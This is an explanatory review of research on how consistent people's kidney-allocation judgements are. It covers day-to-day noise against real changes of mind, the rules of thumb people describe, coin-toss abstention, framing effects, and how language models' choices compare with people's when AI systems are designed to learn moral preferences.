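| Different people, all sessions pooled | 75.2% | 73.4% |

In the larger experiment, models of the same person disagreed about 20% of the time. Models of a simulated person who followed a rule perfectly would disagree about 11% of the time, so the remaining nine percentage points suggest that people answered differently from day to day. This estimate assumes that real people's rules are about as easy to learn as the simulated person's.

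Models trained on the same person's answers from sessions on different days agreed with each other only about six points more than models of different people did. The team found this surprising, but the comparison understates people's consistency. Each single-session model was trained on 60 answers, while the models of different people were trained on up to 600 each, and more data reduces accidental differences between models.

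### A change of mind or noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Each patient was described by eight facts, including the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six questions again came back twice in every session. On the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. On the two hardest, the facts split four against four. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were again less consistent on close calls, even though the team estimated each person's weights only from questions that didn't repeat, which avoids the circularity in the earlier study.

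To look for real changes of view, the team measured how stable each person's answers were and how well models trained on that person's different sessions agreed. They then split people at the median on both measures, giving four groups.

| | Models mostly agree | Models mostly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mostly repeat | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers often change | 55 people | 153 people |

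The 196 people who mostly repeated their answers tended to use fewer facts as the sessions went on. The group of 55 kept using many facts with roughly the same weights, which fits someone who has settled values but finds many of the choices close. The group of 153 also used many facts, but the weights kept changing.

Noise can move the weights even if the 153 people's values stay the same. Someone who answers partly at random gives the model different random answers to fit in each session. The team's measure of movement also adds up the changes since the first session, so it can only rise.

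The time between sessions is better evidence of whether answers vary by chance or change lastingly. If they vary only by chance, answers given ten days apart should agree as often as answers given a day apart, whereas lasting change would make agreement fall as the gap grows. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell with time, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Noise and change also affect prediction differently. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 14% of the time, a model that knows all her usual answers will still be wrong 14% of the time, however recent its training. If her values change, the error grows as the training data get older. The results show some noise and some change. Neural networks trained on individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147. For the 153, the error also grew with the number of questions since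 training, although this was clear for only three of the four training sessions.

Even a steady trend doesn't show that people's views improved. Those who came to use fewer facts may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts per patient. A designer should prefer the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. The researchers concede that even a long record of choices can't show which happened for a given person, because it doesn't include her reasons.

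The public's moral answers may be less stable than these figures suggest. Of the 1,410 people who took part, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks, and people who stay to the end are probably more careful than those who leave.

### How people reach a decision

Researchers can learn more about people's reasons by talking to them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each person explained three choices, two of which came from the hard questions in Boerstler's larger experiment.

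Four people gave the patients points. One of them counted three advantages for patient A (dependents, years of life and a normal weight) and two for patient B, and chose A. Eight people based at least one hard choice on a single prominent fact. One of them felt that the pros and cons cancelled out, and picked whoever had waited longest. Ten people applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a fact before using it. One of them considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there are one or two children.

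Four of the 20 people changed their minds while explaining their answers. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Four people wanted more information and said it might change their answer. If such a person guesses the missing information differently on different days, her answers will vary even though her values are the same.

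These habits help explain why a fixed weighted sum fits some people badly. Suppose a woman cares whether a patient has children but not how many. She prefers a parent of one to a childless patient who would gain five more years of life. She also prefers a parent of one to a parent of two who would gain two fewer years. If each child has weight *d* and each year of life has weight *y*, the first choice requires *d* > 5*y* and the second requires *d* < 2*y*. No positive weights satisfy both. Replacing the number of children with a yes-or-no feature would fit her choices, but not those of people who care about the number.

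Another participant put years of life first and considered dependents only when the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years, and there are three patients.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

This rule chooses A over B and B over C because the years in each pair are close, so dependents decide. But it chooses C over A because a six-year difference is not close. Models that give each patient one score, such as the Bradley–Terry model, can't represent this cycle.

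Many participants nevertheless said that assigning weights best described their method, although they could say only which facts weighed more, not how much. Some also confused the method they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. A weighted sum may therefore be closer to how people think they should decide than to how they do decide.

The same research group has since built a model that allows for thresholds. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, first transform each fact by a learned rule and then add up the results. In its basic form, the probability of choosing patient *x* over patient *z* is

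$$P(x \succ z)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i)-\sum_i h_i(z_i)\Big)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is fact *i* about patient *x*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the learned rule for that fact, and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the ETHICS utility model. An ordinary weighted sum is the special case where every *h<sub>i</sub>* multiplies the fact by a constant. A fuller version lets the rule for one fact depend on another.

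Cousins and colleagues fitted the new model to individual participants in Boerstler's two experiments. It predicted 90% of choices in both, while logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, predicted 90% and 89%. On simulated people who followed known rules of thumb, the new model scored 89% and logistic regression 85%. The difference may have been smaller with real people partly because they gave their usual answers to the repeated questions only 93% to 96% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

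The new model is more useful for showing how someone may be deciding. In the model fitted to one participant's answers, a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. Its accuracy for this person was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression, so accuracy alone gives little reason to believe its account over the simpler one. The fitted model still gives each patient a score, so it can't represent the cycle between A, B and C.

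### People who would rather toss a coin

Surveys that force a choice can also create preferences that people wouldn't otherwise express. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to toss a coin. The table shows the number of votes for the more popular patient in each pair, for the other patient and for the coin toss.

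| Group | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could toss a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could toss a coin to choose between patients did so 30% of the time. If they tossed it only when they thought the patients had equal claims, those votes should split evenly when people have to choose, giving the more popular patients about 77% of all votes. The group that had to choose gave them 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the votes that would have gone to the coin went to the more popular patient.

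Many people who choose the coin toss therefore seem to slightly prefer one patient without wanting that preference to decide who gets the kidney. In the team's example, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather toss a coin if they can. An optimiser like Freedman's, which breaks ties by the order of the scores, would give the lighter drinker the kidney every time.

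A coin answer can have other meanings too. Both patients may seem so deserving that the person can't bear to turn either away, or she may not want to be responsible for the decision. McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations into formulas. If people toss a coin because the patients are too similar, then

$$P(\text{coin})=\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{d}+e^{-d}+e^{\lambda}}$$

where *d* is the difference between the patients' utilities and *λ* is the person's readiness to toss. If *λ* is 1, she tosses 58% of the time when the patients are equal and 12% of the time when they differ by 3.

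Another of the formulas predicts that she tosses a coin more often when both patients are highly deserving. With *λ* again at 1, it gives a 79% chance of a toss between two patients with utilities of 3, and a 33% chance between two with utilities of 1. The similarity formula predicts 58% for both pairs, because the patients in each pair have equal utilities.

The team fitted the formulas to 106 people, using 20 answers from each. The similarity formula was the best fit for 29 of them and the "both deserving" formula for 22. For another 11, the best fit was a formula in which people toss the coin more often as the gap between the patients widens. That pattern is hard to explain, which suggests that some of the fits are accidents. A neural network was the best fit for 30 people, but its median performance on new answers was slightly worse than random guessing. Twenty answers are too few to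 say with confidence why a particular person hesitates. But no single formula fitted everyone, so a designer shouldn't assume that every coin answer means the person sees a tie.

### Language models seldom hesitate

In the study that Dickerson and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, language models hardly ever took the coin when it was offered. Claude 3.5 Haiku took it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed how often some models hesitated, but hesitation remained rare. Newer models may do better.

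One fact also tended to dominate the models' choices. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues contrast this with people, who seem to balance several considerations, but their figures for people are averages, which can hide how each person decides. If 60% of people always chose the younger patient and 40% always chose the lighter drinker, the average would look balanced even though no individual had weighed both facts. In the interviews, eight of the 20 people settled a hard choice by one fact, but they picked different facts. A single model that answers everyone's questions would apply the same one each time.

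On 14 questions, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' choices. This suggests that if one model replaced many decision-makers, its choices would reflect little of their disagreement. The figures don't show that a model is more rigid than a typical person, because most of the variety among people probably comes from their holding different views, and one person asked repeatedly would vary less.

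Fine-tuning also helped when people could toss a coin, as it had with forced choices. It raised Qwen-3-14B's accuracy from 45% to 66%, while a simple decision tree reached 64%. The four fine-tuned models learned to choose the coin, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin answers were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. If people chose the coin about 30% of the time, as in McElfresh's first study, a model that placed its coin answers at random would misplace about 70% of them. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned roughly how often people choose the coin, but not much about which cases lead them to choose it.

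### Framing effects

People's answers can shift with the wording or order of questions. McElfresh and colleagues note that these framing effects can also come from the set of available answers. In their own experiment, adding the coin-flip option changed the balance of votes between the patients. Advice can also affect answers. In a 2020 experiment cited by Boerstler and colleagues, people's kidney decisions varied with the kind of feedback they received and where it came from.

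Suppose an owner says her robot should "keep a neighbour's secret", but a week later says it should not "hide the truth from his wife", and both phrases describe the same act of staying silent. A robot built to predict her answers should learn both labels and the wording that produced each. It would then predict her well, but anyone could get it to stay silent by describing the silence as keeping a secret. To act coherently, a robot has to give the same answer to both descriptions, so it must overrule one of her labels.

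The labels don't determine which answer to overrule. The second is better informed if the wording about secrets makes her forget the wife, but the first is better informed if the wording about truth makes her forget her promise to say nothing. Someone has to decide which considerations matter before deciding which wording distorts them, and that is the kind of moral judgement the learning route was meant to get from the labels.

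Many cases are easier. Nobody thinks a patient's claim to a kidney depends on her position on the screen, so researchers can shuffle the positions and average the answers. And some apparent framing effects aren't inconsistencies. A person who picks the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but a coin toss when one is offered, may consistently believe that the difference between the patients is real but too small to decide who lives. As with Diamond's coin toss, a designer can represent her view by including the fairness of the procedure in the outcome. Designers therefore have to judge which shifts are errors, because correcting all of them would discard this view and copying all of them would preserve the effects of screen position.

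### Repeating, deliberating and abstaining

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions when the stakes are high and the choices are likely to be difficult. The majority of three independent answers is more reliable than one. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority will match it about 95% of the time, but if she gives it only 60% of the time, the gain is small. Repetition therefore helps least with the people whose answers are hardest to interpret. On the least stable question in the larger experiment, about one person in six gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time.

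Repeating the questions also reveals only her usual answer, which may be out of date if she has changed her mind. Researchers can check for this by looking at the order of her answers, and then give recent ones more weight. That would suit the owner who switched from "wrong" to "acceptable" halfway through, but for the owner who alternates, it would just favour whatever she said last. It therefore seems better to repeat the questions first and decide how to weight the answers afterwards, though this takes time that most participants didn't want to give.

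The evidence for deliberation is thinner. Slower answers were no more stable, and in the study of 404 people, those who took longer gave slightly less stable answers, perhaps because they found the questions harder. Asking for reasons, rather than just allowing more time, did lead some people in the interviews to notice considerations they had missed. But each person was interviewed only once, so nobody knows whether the revised opinions would have lasted. The better argument for asking is that reasons can help distinguish a change of mind from a lapse of attention. If an owner explains that she now thinks the neighbour's wife is in danger, her robot has grounds to follow the new answer that it would lack if she had only clicked another button.

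Letting people abstain has the most direct support, because the coin experiment showed that forced choices misrepresent many people's views. A single coin option doesn't show why someone chose it, so a survey could offer the more specific answers that Dickerson's team offered the language models. An answer of "I need more information" would be a reason to improve the description of the case, while "Both patients are too similar" would be a reason to use a lottery.

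A machine can also abstain, by passing close calls to a person. Models trained to predict when people would choose a coin flip did poorly, but a system could simply refer any case in which the two patients' scores are close. In both stability studies, those were the cases on which people most often contradicted themselves. The person who receives the case may do the same, so if she decides alone and only once, which patient she chooses may still depend on the day she is asked.
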